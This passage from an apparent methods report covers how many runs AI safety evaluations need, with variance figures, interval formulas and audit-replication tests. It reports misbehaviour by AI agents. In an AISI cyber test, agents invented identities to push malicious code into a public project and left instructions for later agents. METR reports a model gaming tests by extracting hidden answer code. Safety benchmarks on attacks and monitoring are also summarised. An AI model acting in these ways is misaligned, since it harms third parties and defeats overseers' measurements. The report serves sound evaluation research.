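The average scores still ranked the responses about equally well at all three temperatures, correlating at about 0.88 with the true order. Averages over many items can be just as stable. *PASTABench* (2026) tests whether models can monitor an agent and interrupt it at the right moment. Seven open-weight models judged 1,139 agent transcripts eight times each at temperature 0.7. Most of the scores had standard deviations below one percentage point, and the largest was 1.22. A noisy grader may therefore be good enough to compare two models on a large test, but not to decide whether a single transcript counts as a violation.

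Repeated grading can't reveal a mistake that the grader makes every time. Zhang and colleagues found that their pass/fail jailbreak grader flagged 61–70% of responses to harmless requests that contained no attack. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a test of whether simulated agents commit murder, in which an earlier grader based on GPT-4.1 reported about twice as many murders as it should have. The size of the error also differed between models, so it could have distorted their ranking as well as their scores.

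### Early divergence in agent runs

Bjarnason and colleagues ran the largest study of variation in agents, collecting 60,000 transcripts. They tested three models, each with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and returns the results) and at two temperatures. Each combination attempted the 500 software-repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified ten times. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, the range mentioned earlier, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points. Scores on a test with only 50 equally unstable tasks would vary about three times as much, because fewer flips between pass and fail would cancel out.

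Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores more stable. The standard deviation was higher at zero in four of the six pairs of model and scaffold, although ten runs give only a rough estimate of it. The setting did change some of the scores. With one scaffold, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at zero, so a tester who chose zero for repeatability would have measured a much weaker agent.

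Two runs of the same task usually diverged within the first 1% of the transcript. For DeepSWE-preview with the simpler scaffold, the median position of the first different token was 5th at temperature 1 and 56th at temperature zero. In one example, Qwen3-32B had to change how the Paginator component works in Django, a framework for building websites. Two runs at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning, then one continued with a plan to search for the Paginator class and the other with a plan to check the Django source code. The first run searched a single file, eventually inserted its change in the wrong place, and broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place, and solved the task.

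Such differences compound because a different search returns different files, which leads to different edits, so later steps start from a different version of the program. The runs may stay different unless the agent notices its mistake and undoes it.

In *SaaS-Bench*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe how one such mistake spread through a task in office software. The agent had to register a company as a customer, but the form created an individual customer with the company's name attached. The agent then added two invoices, a payment and a journal entry to the wrong record. A later report showed both names next to the expected balance, and the agent took this as confirmation that everything was correct. It lost 10 of the task's 33 points because of the mistake, although the check on the customer record was worth only one. Shi and colleagues reset the software to the same state before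 every attempt, but the average score was still about 8 points higher when they took the best of three attempts at each task than when they took a single attempt.

However, an early divergence often doesn't change the outcome. With the simpler scaffold, the model Devstral-2 would solve about 49% of tasks in all five attempts and about 24% in none. So nearly three quarters of tasks would have the same outcome every time, even though the texts diverged almost immediately. Bjarnason and colleagues expect results to vary more on longer tasks, which is plausible, but they did not measure variation against task length.

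A stable average can also hide tasks whose results change from run to run. *AgentLens* (2026), another coding benchmark, tested the model GLM-5.1 five times. The overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but the model passed 16 of the 32 test items in some runs and failed them in others. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) points out that an agent can write secure code in one run and vulnerable code in the next, and that an average does not reveal this.

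### Safety tests of agents

Coding and office benchmarks measure ability. A model's tendency to do something harmful may vary more or less than its ability to fix a bug, so safety tests of agents need their own figures for run-to-run variation. Several tests from 2026 provide them.

*BLINDSPOT* (2026) tests whether agents carry out unsafe multi-step tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, failed 3% of the test's scenarios in a single run and 8% at least once in five runs. The older GPT-4o failed 23% and 42%. This is the clearest evidence that results also vary from run to run in large current models, though they varied much less in the safer GPT-5.6 Sol.

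These failures recur in some scenarios and rarely or never occur in others. If GPT-4o had a 23% chance of failing each scenario, it would fail about 73% of them at least once in five independent runs, but it failed only 42%. The concentration is stronger in *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents. Attacks succeeded in 46.0% of single runs, and at least once in four runs for 55.0% of combinations of task and agent software. Where an attack worked at all, it therefore worked in about 84% of the four runs on average. A single run would have found most of the vulnerable combinations, but four runs are too few to show that the remaining 45% are safe.

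*SkillSafetyBench* (2026) reports more stable results. The team ran 60 of its 155 safety cases three times and found that the overall rate of successful attacks changed little. The number of successful attacks changed in 14 of the 30 risk categories, and in three of those it varied by more than one. The test supports a claim about the overall rate, but not about individual categories. Each category had only two cases on average, so a change in one case can move a category's rate by 50 percentage points.

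Results can also differ between test sessions by more than chance would explain. *Shared SFT Lessons* averages the rates at which simulated agents commit murder and exfiltrate data, with 300 runs for each behaviour. Two models differed by 8.3 percentage points on this average when tested in separate batches, but by 0.2 points when the same team tested them together. With 600 runs per model, sampling noise would rarely produce an 8.3-point gap, which suggests that something in the test conditions had changed. The team now tests models together where possible. Where it can't, it includes the original model in every batch and combines results only if that model's score agrees with earlier measurements.

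### Retraining

Training a model again with the same data and settings can also change how safe it is. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured this for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a particular use. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on questions and answers with no safety-related content. They repeated each training run five times with different random seeds and saved the model after every pass through the data, which gave them 150 versions to test.

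The test was SORRY-Bench, which scores a model by the share of 440 unsafe requests it fulfills. The largest gap between training seeds was for Llama-3.2-1B after four passes through the Dolly dataset, where one seed gave a score of 0.73 and another gave 0.82, a difference of about 40 requests. This is an extreme case, and it includes sampling noise because the models answered at a temperature of 0.7. But scores also differed between training seeds at temperature zero, which removes sampling noise.

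Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case, so the main conclusion held up, but a finer comparison might not have. The fine-tuned Llama models were on average more harmful at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher with only one training run could have concluded otherwise. With two small models and five seeds, the study doesn't show how large the effect is for leading systems. It does show that a claim about a training method needs evidence from more than one trained model, however often the tester repeats the evaluation. A developer who retrains a model also can't assume that the old safety score still applies, even if the data and settings are the same.

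The table brings together the main measurements. The rows use different measures, so the sizes of the changes are not directly comparable.

| Study | What changed between runs | Measure | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larsen | Temperature and sampling seed, 20 runs | Prompts with more than one label | 18–28%, depending on the model |
| Larsen | Sampling seed only, 5 runs | Prompts with more than one label | 5–12% at temperature 0; 13–24% at temperature 1 |
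| Zhang and colleagues | Nothing deliberate | Gap between refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests | 1–6 percentage points |
| Tamba | Nothing deliberate; grader at temperature 1, 20 runs | Disagreement on one borderline item | Up to about 50% |
| Tamba | Nothing deliberate; grader forced to decode greedily | Borderline items with changing verdicts | 1–2 of 7 |
| *PASTABench* | Sampling seed, 8 runs | Monitoring scores over 1,139 transcripts | Standard deviation of at most 1.22 points |
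| Bjarnason and colleagues | Nothing deliberate, 10 runs | Share of 500 coding tasks solved | Range of 2.2–6.0 points |
| *BLINDSPOT* | One run or five | Scenarios with at least one failure | 3% to 8% (GPT-5.6 Sol); 23% to 42% (GPT-4o) |
| *V³AST-Bench* | One run or four | Combinations with at least one successful attack | 46.0% to 55.0% |
| *Shared SFT Lessons* | Separate batches or one session | Difference between two models' misalignment rates | 8.3 points to 0.2 points |
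| Fraser and colleagues | Training seed, with sampling at temperature 0.7 | Share of 440 unsafe requests fulfilled | 0.73 to 0.82 in the most extreme case |

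## How many runs does a safety claim need?

The number of runs a safety claim needs depends on how far the claim extends beyond the runs already made. A claim about 200 particular prompts needs less evidence than one about all requests of the same kind, and a claim that a model almost never does something can need thousands of runs.

Evaluation reports have often given no margin of error. Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, and the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models were early exceptions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gave evaluators a general method, which treats a test as an experiment and applies textbook statistics to it. Miller concluded that the Llama 3 report's confidence intervals were probably too narrow for some tests and too wide for others.

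### Variance from prompts and variance from runs

Suppose a tester draws n prompts at random from a large pool of similar ones and runs each prompt k times. The score is the share of runs in which the behaviour occurs, and p is a prompt's event rate. Miller's method gives the variance of the score in four steps:

1. A single run counts as 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Its variance is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and zero when the model always does the same thing.
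2. Averaging k independent runs of a prompt divides this variance by k.
3. Event rates differ between prompts, so another draw of prompts would give another score even if the tester knew every rate exactly. This adds the variance of p between prompts.
4. Averaging over n prompts divides the total by n.

variance of the score = (variance of p between prompts)/n + (mean of p(1 − p))/(nk)

The standard error is the square root of this variance, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

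Suppose a test has 200 prompts, 160 with an event rate p of 0 and 40 with a rate of 0.5. The average rate is 10%. The variance of p between prompts is (160 × 0.1² + 40 × 0.4²)/200 = 0.04, and the mean of p(1 − p) is 40 × 0.25/200 = 0.05. With one run per prompt, the variance of the score is 0.04/200 + 0.05/200 = 0.00045, so the standard error is 2.1 percentage points. For reruns of the same 200 prompts, the first term is excluded because it comes from the choice of prompts, and the standard error is 1.6 points.

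| Test | Total runs | Standard error for new prompts | Standard error for a rerun of the same prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 prompts, 1 run each | 200 | 2.1 points | 1.6 points |
| 200 prompts, 10 runs each | 2,000 | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 200 prompts, unlimited runs | Unlimited | 1.4 points | 0 |
| 2,000 prompts, 1 run each | 2,000 | 0.7 points | 0.5 points |

Running each prompt more times reduces rerun noise, but it can't make up for a small set of prompts. With 200 prompts, going from one run each to ten cuts the rerun error by two thirds. The error for new prompts falls by less than a third, and no number of reruns can bring it below 1.4 points. Using the same 2,000 runs on 2,000 different prompts gives the same rerun error and less than half the error for new prompts.

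But new prompts are often expensive, especially in agent evaluations, where each one may need its own simulated network or office. If a new prompt costs c times as much as a run, the formula implies that the best number of runs per prompt is the square root of c × (mean of p(1 − p))/(variance of p between prompts). In the example, if a new prompt costs 20 times as much as a run, the best number is five. Repeated runs are also the only direct way to learn which prompts are unstable.

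The table separates two quantities that Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) name in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the fixed questions in a test, and "generalized accuracy" is performance on the wider population of similar questions. *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the work, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It also says that the usual formula, the standard deviation of the results divided by √n, gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. In the example, the usual formula gives 2.1 points, but the correct figure is 1.6 if the tester only cares about the 200 prompts.

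Pooling repeated answers as if they were independent is the opposite mistake. A tester who treats ten answers to each of 200 prompts as 2,000 independent results would calculate a standard error of 0.7 points for new prompts instead of 1.5. Treating similar prompts as independent also understates the error. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and when Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Safety prompts often come in groups too. If the 200 prompts were 20 requests, each phrased ten ways, and the phrasing didn't affect the event rate, the standard error with one run per prompt would be 4.7 points.

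A claim that one model is safer than another needs its own calculation. If both answer the same prompts, the tester should work with the difference on each prompt, because some prompts are hard for both models and that shared difficulty cancels out. Miller's formula for the number of prompts is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/k + σ_B²/k)/δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, ω² is the variance between prompts of the difference in the two models' rates, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the models' means of p(1 − p). The constants give a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. Miller's example has two models whose rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5. He finds that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions when there is no run-to-run noise, but he uses ω² = 1/9 where his own formula gives 1/12, so 727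 questions are enough. With ω² = 1/12 and run-to-run noise included, going from one run to ten on a test of 198 questions lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to about 7, so small tests can't support claims of modest improvement even with many runs.

### Ten attempts at one simulated attack

Agent tests are often too expensive to run hundreds of times. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulation of an attack on a corporate network that it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation, in 3 of its 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports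 that a later version (checkpoint) of the same model finished in 6 of 10.

The success rate seems to have doubled, but ten attempts say little about a rate. For x events in n runs, a good approximation to the 95% interval is Wilson's formula:

(x + 1.92)/(n + 3.84) ± 1.96/(n + 3.84) × √(x(n − x)/n + 0.96)

This gives 11% to 60% for the earlier checkpoint and 31% to 83% for the newer one. The simpler rule of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors fails with counts this small. After 0 successes in 10, for example, it gives an interval of 0% to 0%.

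Overlapping intervals don't show whether two rates differ, so the tester needs an interval for the difference itself. Built from the two Wilson intervals, it runs from −12 to +60 points. By Fisher's exact test, if the two checkpoints were equally good, chance alone would divide the nine successes in the 20 attempts at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The results are compatible with no improvement and with a very large one. To detect a rise from 30% to 60% with 80% probability, AISI would have needed about 40 attempts per checkpoint, each using up to 100 million tokens.

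AISI had other evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger. The newer checkpoint finished a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one had failed to finish it. By itself, this is weak evidence of a higher success rate, because a model that finishes 30% of the time has a 3% chance of failing ten times in a row, and a model that finishes 10% of the time has a 35% chance. The claim that Mythos Preview *can* finish The Last Ones is much safer, because a single success is enough to establish it.

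AISI also reports the average number of steps completed, which was 22 of 32 for the earlier checkpoint. This is more informative than reporting only whether a run finished. AISI's charts shade the range from the worst run to the best at each token budget. Readers shouldn't mistake this range for a confidence interval, because it can only widen as runs accumulate, whereas a confidence interval narrows.

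These intervals don't cover other networks, because all ten attempts are runs of one task and contain no information about variation between tasks. For its set of shorter cyber tasks, AISI uses the hierarchical bootstrap, which accounts for variation between tasks as well as between runs. This method repeatedly draws a new set of tasks from the original set, with some tasks appearing more than once and others not at all, then draws runs within each task in the same way and recalculates the result. The spread of results over 1,000 such draws shows the uncertainty. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI would learn almost nothing from more runs of those six, so it needs more long tasks.

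### Bayesian estimates for small samples

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution that describes what the tester considers plausible before seeing the data, and updates it with the results. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at first, the estimated rate after x events in n runs is (x + 1)/(n + 2). Three events in ten runs give an estimate of 33%, with a 95% interval of 11% to 61%, almost the same as Wilson's.

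The method is more useful for judging whether the newer checkpoint is better, which is what readers of the AISI results will want to know. With the same prior for both checkpoints, the probability that the newer one has the higher success rate on The Last Ones is about 90%. This is consistent with Fisher's test, because the results favour an improvement but not strongly enough to rule out chance.

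With few runs, the prior can matter as much as the data. Under a prior that treats every event rate as equally plausible, ten runs without a harmful answer give an estimated rate of 8%, which may be far too high for a well-trained model. A tester can use earlier results as the prior instead, but then has to argue that the earlier system was similar enough to the one being tested.

Hierarchical models avoid some of this by estimating the prior from the test itself. They assume that the rates for different tasks come from a common distribution and pull each estimate towards the average, most strongly where there are few runs. Suppose attacks succeed in 30% of cases overall, and the variation between categories means this average should count as much as about ten runs. A category where two out of two attacks succeeded would then get an estimate of (3 + 2)/(10 + 2), or 42%, rather than 100%.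 This estimate is more sensible, but the method can hide a category that really is different, and two runs are too few to tell whether this one is.

Keller and colleagues use a related approach, generalized linear mixed models. In a simple version, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the language model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and the difficulties follow a bell curve. The researchers fitted such models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks and often got narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler methods gave. These intervals depend on more assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check against the data. The fitted models also separate variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question. The language models averaged about 83% on two groups of reasoning questions, one about small tables of data and one about logical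 fallacies, but they answered individual table questions more consistently. Extra runs per question would therefore improve the precision of the fallacy scores more than that of the table scores, which would benefit more from extra questions.

### Counting runs, not actions

An agent can misbehave several times in one run, so the tester must decide whether to count actions or runs. In July 2026, AISI found that some agents in a cyber test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the open internet. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. AISI's August 2026 *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs.

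The event rate is the share of runs with at least one unsanctioned action, which is 10 in 122, or 8.2%. The rate is based on runs because a run is the smallest unit that starts afresh. Dividing the 19 unsanctioned actions by the 122 runs gives 15.6%, but this isn't an event rate because the actions weren't independent. An agent that creates a false identity to push its code is likely to use it, and according to the report, most of the 19 came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent.

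| Model | Runs | Actions | Runs with at least one action | Event rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 17 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4–35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 2 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5–14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0–8.0% |
| All models | 122 | 19 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5–14.4% |

The overall rate describes AISI's mix of models more than any single model, and a test with more runs of Mythos 5 would have given a higher figure. The intervals are also probably too narrow, because the runs weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it had to go beyond its intended scope to solve the task. A correctly configured test might have a different event rate.

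AISI says it cannot tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings, and the data support that caution. They do show that the behaviour occurred. The difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is also larger than chance would normally produce if the runs were independent. The shared files weaken that comparison, because one agent's choices may have made misbehaviour easier for the next.

### When nothing happens

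Many safety tests end with no events at all. Such a result still limits how high the event rate can plausibly be. If each run has an event rate of p, the probability of seeing no events in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. This bound is slightly lower than the upper limit of a two-sided interval for the same data, because it puts the whole 5% on one side.

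| Runs with no events | 95% upper bound on the event rate | Chance of missing a behaviour with a rate of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 99% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | Less than 0.01% |

A behaviour that never appears in 100 runs could still have a rate of 3%. A test of that size would miss a behaviour with a rate of 1 in 1,000 90% of the time, yet the behaviour would occur about 1,000 times a day in a service that handles a million similar requests daily.

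The bound covers only the conditions tested, and it assumes the grader never misses an event. A grader that catches half of them doubles the bound to about 6/n. The way runs are spread over prompts also matters. Suppose 1% of prompts always trigger a behaviour and the rest never do. One run on each of 100 prompts would miss the behaviour 37% of the time. Ten runs on each of ten prompts would miss it 90% of the time, because repeating a harmless prompt gives no information about the others. In such cases, the n in 3/n for a claim about new prompts is closer to the number of prompts than to the number of runs.

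### At least once, or every time

A single event rate doesn't show how a model behaves over several attempts, so researchers often use two other measures. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For one task with success rate p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Testers calculate the chance of at least one success and the chance of success in every attempt for each task, then average each over tasks. They shouldn't put the average success rate into the formulas. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, with one of their two scaffolds, solved 34.4% of coding tasks in a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five. If every task had a success rate of 34.4%, the model would be expected to solve 88% at least once and 0.5% in all five. The measured figures are much closer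 together because the model nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others.

A tester who has made m runs of a task and seen c successes can estimate both measures by counting the possible sets of k runs. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b runs from a:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k)

estimated pass^k = C(c, k)/C(m, k)

In AISI's simulation, 3 of 10 attempts succeeded. There are 252 ways to choose five of those attempts, and 21 of them contain only failures, so estimated pass@5 is 92%. Estimated pass^5 is zero because there were only three successes. These estimates are uncertain because they come from only ten attempts. Putting the ends of the earlier interval, 11% and 60%, into the formula for pass@5 gives a range of about 43% to 99%.

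An attacker who can retry without penalty needs only one success, so pass@k is the right measure of a dangerous capability. For a safeguard that has to hold every time, the relevant measure is pass^k, with a refusal counted as a success. In the test with 200 prompts, the share with at least one harmful answer rises on average from 10% with one run to 19.4% with five. It levels off at 20% because only 40 prompts ever produce a harmful answer. A reported attack success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts per prompt.

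### Forecasting what happens at deployment scale

Even a test with 10,000 runs is tiny next to a popular service, which may process billions of requests a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict from a small test what will happen with far more queries. They don't record only whether each query produced the behaviour. For each query they measure the elicitation probability, which is the event rate for that query, and study how the highest values grow as the number of queries increases. Their main method has four steps:

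1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query, by sampling it many times or by reading the probability of a particular harmful output from the model.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the share of queries that score at least ψ.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected at deployment.

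A simplified example with invented numbers uses two points instead of ten. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.1% and the worst in 1,000 has 1%. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61, and the straight line implies that it falls by another third with every further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The forecast is therefore 4.6% for the worst query in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000, even though the test may have produced no harmful answers.

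The combined risk across all queries matters as well as the risk from the worst one. With one answer per query, the probability of at least one harmful answer is 1 minus the product of the (1 − p) terms, where p is each query's elicitation probability. If 100,000 queries each had an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, this would be 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. An alternative that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34%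 for the main method. Forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, or of a keyword within it, because this takes little compute. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and checked for a keyword anywhere in them. This is closer to real misuse, although a keyword doesn't prove that the instructions would work. Forecasts of whether the worst query would exceed a 50% elicitation probability were correct in 75% of cases.

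The forecasts depend on several assumptions:

- The test queries and the deployment queries come from the same distribution. An attacker who changes approach after each refusal breaks this assumption.
- The highest scores follow the straight line, which is true of many distributions but not all, and the test is large enough to reach that part of the curve.
- Ten values are enough to fit the line, although one unusual query can tilt it.
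- The line continues as far as the forecast needs. Jones and colleagues checked it only for deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test, well short of the billions of queries that motivate the method.

The 3/n bound needs no assumption about the shape of the tail, but it is loose. After 1,000 different queries with no events, it still allows about 300 events in the next 100,000. A forecast can give a much narrower range, and its reliability depends on how closely the test queries resemble real use.

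### The dispute over deterministic evaluation

All these calculations treat a model's outputs as random. Some evaluators instead fix the output by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the test cheaper and easier to rerun. It also helps engineers trace the effect of an edit. If they change one line of the system prompt and only three answers change, they can look for a fault in those three. With sampled answers, other differences would appear by chance and obscure the effect of the edit.

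Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that tests that read one answer per prompt hide the behaviour users meet, because they discard the rest of the output distribution. They report that dangerous completions appeared only when they sampled repeatedly and varied the prompts, so estimates from deterministic runs were too low. They also point out that determinism makes an exploit work reliably once an attacker has found it. They think evaluators should want the frequencies of different outcomes to stay stable across seeds and hardware, even if individual answers differ.

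Joshi and colleagues are right to criticize single-answer tests, and the tail-risk study with 10,000 samples per query supports them. But part of their evidence comes from paraphrased and reordered prompts, and a deterministic test with more prompts could reveal those failures too. They also treat repeatable arithmetic and greedy decoding as closely linked, although these are separate choices. A server with batch-invariant kernels can sample at temperature 1 with a different recorded seed for each run, so the tester gets a sample of the distribution and can still repeat any answer exactly. Joshi and colleagues accept that bit-identical outputs are extremely valuable for debugging, regression testing and some scientific audits.

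Greedy decoding (temperature zero) doesn't guarantee a more precise score. Miller gives an example of true/false questions on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, the variance between questions is 1/12 and sampling adds 1/6, for a total of 1/4 per question. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. This removes the sampling noise but raises the variance between questions to 1/4, so the total stays the same. It also means that averaging repeated runs can't reduce the total, whereas at temperature 1 it could bring the total down towards 1/12.

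Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. If a model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly between one third and 1, its average score is 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature zero. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce variance. When the model answers with a single token, he recommends reading that token's probability directly, which removes the sampling noise without changing the model's behaviour.

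A claim about how often a deployed model behaves unsafely should come from sampled runs at the settings users get. Fixed decoding is better for finding the effect of a particular change. It can support a claim about rates only if the product uses it, and even then the tester needs enough prompts, because a score that stays the same on every rerun can still be wrong about new requests.

### Current guidance

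Official guidance tells evaluators to plan how many runs to do but doesn't give a number. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 31, 2026 on a draft, NIST AI 800-2. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's practices as voluntary and organised into three stages, from defining objectives to analysing and reporting results.

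Ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the UK, the US, Japan and the European Union, have since built on that draft. The network's *Best Practice* (2026) tells outside evaluators to choose numbers of test items and trials that balance statistical power against budget. It recommends a power analysis, a calculation like Miller's for two models, to judge whether a benchmark has enough items. It leaves open whether versions of a test that use less computing power count as good practice.

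This advice applies mainly to automated tests of what a model can do. The document excludes the interpretation of results, tests of agents (although it says many of its practices also suit them), and propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Most claims about event rates are claims about propensity. A developer who says that a model complies with fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful requests can't cite an official minimum number of runs. Supporting that claim with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independent runs without a harmful answer, according to the 3/n bound.

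## When has an audit failed to replicate?

Suppose two auditors test the same model for the same harmful behaviour. Auditor A sees it in 6 of 50 runs (12%) and Auditor B in 1 of 50 (2%). These results show neither a failed replication nor a successful one. If the event rate were the same in both audits, chance alone would split the seven events at least this unevenly about 11% of the time (Fisher's exact test). But the rates could also differ substantially, because the 95% interval for the difference between them runs from about −1 to +22 percentage points.

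### Showing a difference and showing agreement

If the true rates were 12% and 2%, each auditor would need 100 to 120 runs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 12 events in 100 runs against 2 in 100, the p-value would be 0.01. The auditors should fix the number of runs in advance, because if they keep adding runs and stop as soon as the p-value drops below 0.05, they will find false differences more than 5% of the time.

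Showing that two results agree usually takes more runs than showing that they differ. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model, which stores its weights in fewer bits, performs as well as the original. None stated in advance how small the difference had to be for the models to count as equivalent. Singh points out that failing to find a difference is not evidence of equivalence, because a small enough test won't detect any difference.

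The standard method is called two one-sided tests:

1. Before seeing the results, choose a margin m, the largest difference that would not matter for the decision at hand.
2. Test whether the true difference is below +m, and separately whether it is above −m, each at the 5% level.
3. Claim equivalence only if both tests succeed. This is the same as requiring the 90% interval for the difference to lie entirely between −m and +m.

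If both audits have the same true rate p, the number of runs each auditor needs for an 80% chance of success is roughly:

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 2p(1 − p)/m²

| Margin, with a true rate of 7% in both audits | Runs per auditor |
|---|---|
| ±10 points | 110 |
| ±5 points | 450 |
| ±2 points | 2,800 |

Singh's formula uses 0.84 where it should use 1.28. The value 0.84 is right for a single test, but a claim of equivalence has to pass two, so the resulting sample size gives only a 60% chance of showing equivalence when the models are equal. In Singh's main example, the required number of test questions should be about 3,780, not 2,730.

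Auditors who can't agree on a margin can report the narrowest one their data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of whether models can report on their own computation, does this. For A and B, that margin is about 18 points, which is too wide to be useful.

A difference can also be statistically significant and still too small to matter. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, scored 60,112 responses from six leading models, some of them working inside scaffolds. The average safety score fell by 0.8 points with one scaffold, ReAct. The drop was statistically significant but within the ±2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for treating scores as equivalent. Two very large audits could differ in this way without contradicting each other.

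Results can also disagree when their averages are equal. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. In 145 of them, the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. Two audits could likewise find the same event rate while the behaviour occurs on different prompts. Auditors who use the same prompts should compare results prompt by prompt, and run each prompt several times so that they don't mistake sampling noise for disagreement.

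### Three explanations for a real gap

If larger samples confirm the gap between A and B, the auditors may have used different protocols, the system may have changed between the audits, or A may have published only its most striking results. These explanations predict different outcomes when the auditors repeat each other's work.

| Explanation | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Different protocol | Both auditors run both protocols on the same system in the same period | The rate depends on the protocol, whoever runs it |
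| Changed system | A repeats the original protocol and compares new outputs with saved ones | The rate changes, and so does the output distribution |
| Selective reporting | A repeats the published test on an unchanged system and discloses all other tests | The rate falls although nothing else has changed |

### A different protocol

The grader is the easiest part of a protocol to check, because the auditors can exchange transcripts and grade each other's without new runs. If B's grader counts only two of A's six events, grading explains much of the gap. Such effects can be large. In an example from Singh, changing only the filter that extracts a model's final answer from its text raised the model's measured accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 23.2% to 56.6%.

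In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reported a more extreme case. METR measures the length of a task by how long it would take a skilled person, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. During the test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated these attempts.

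| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

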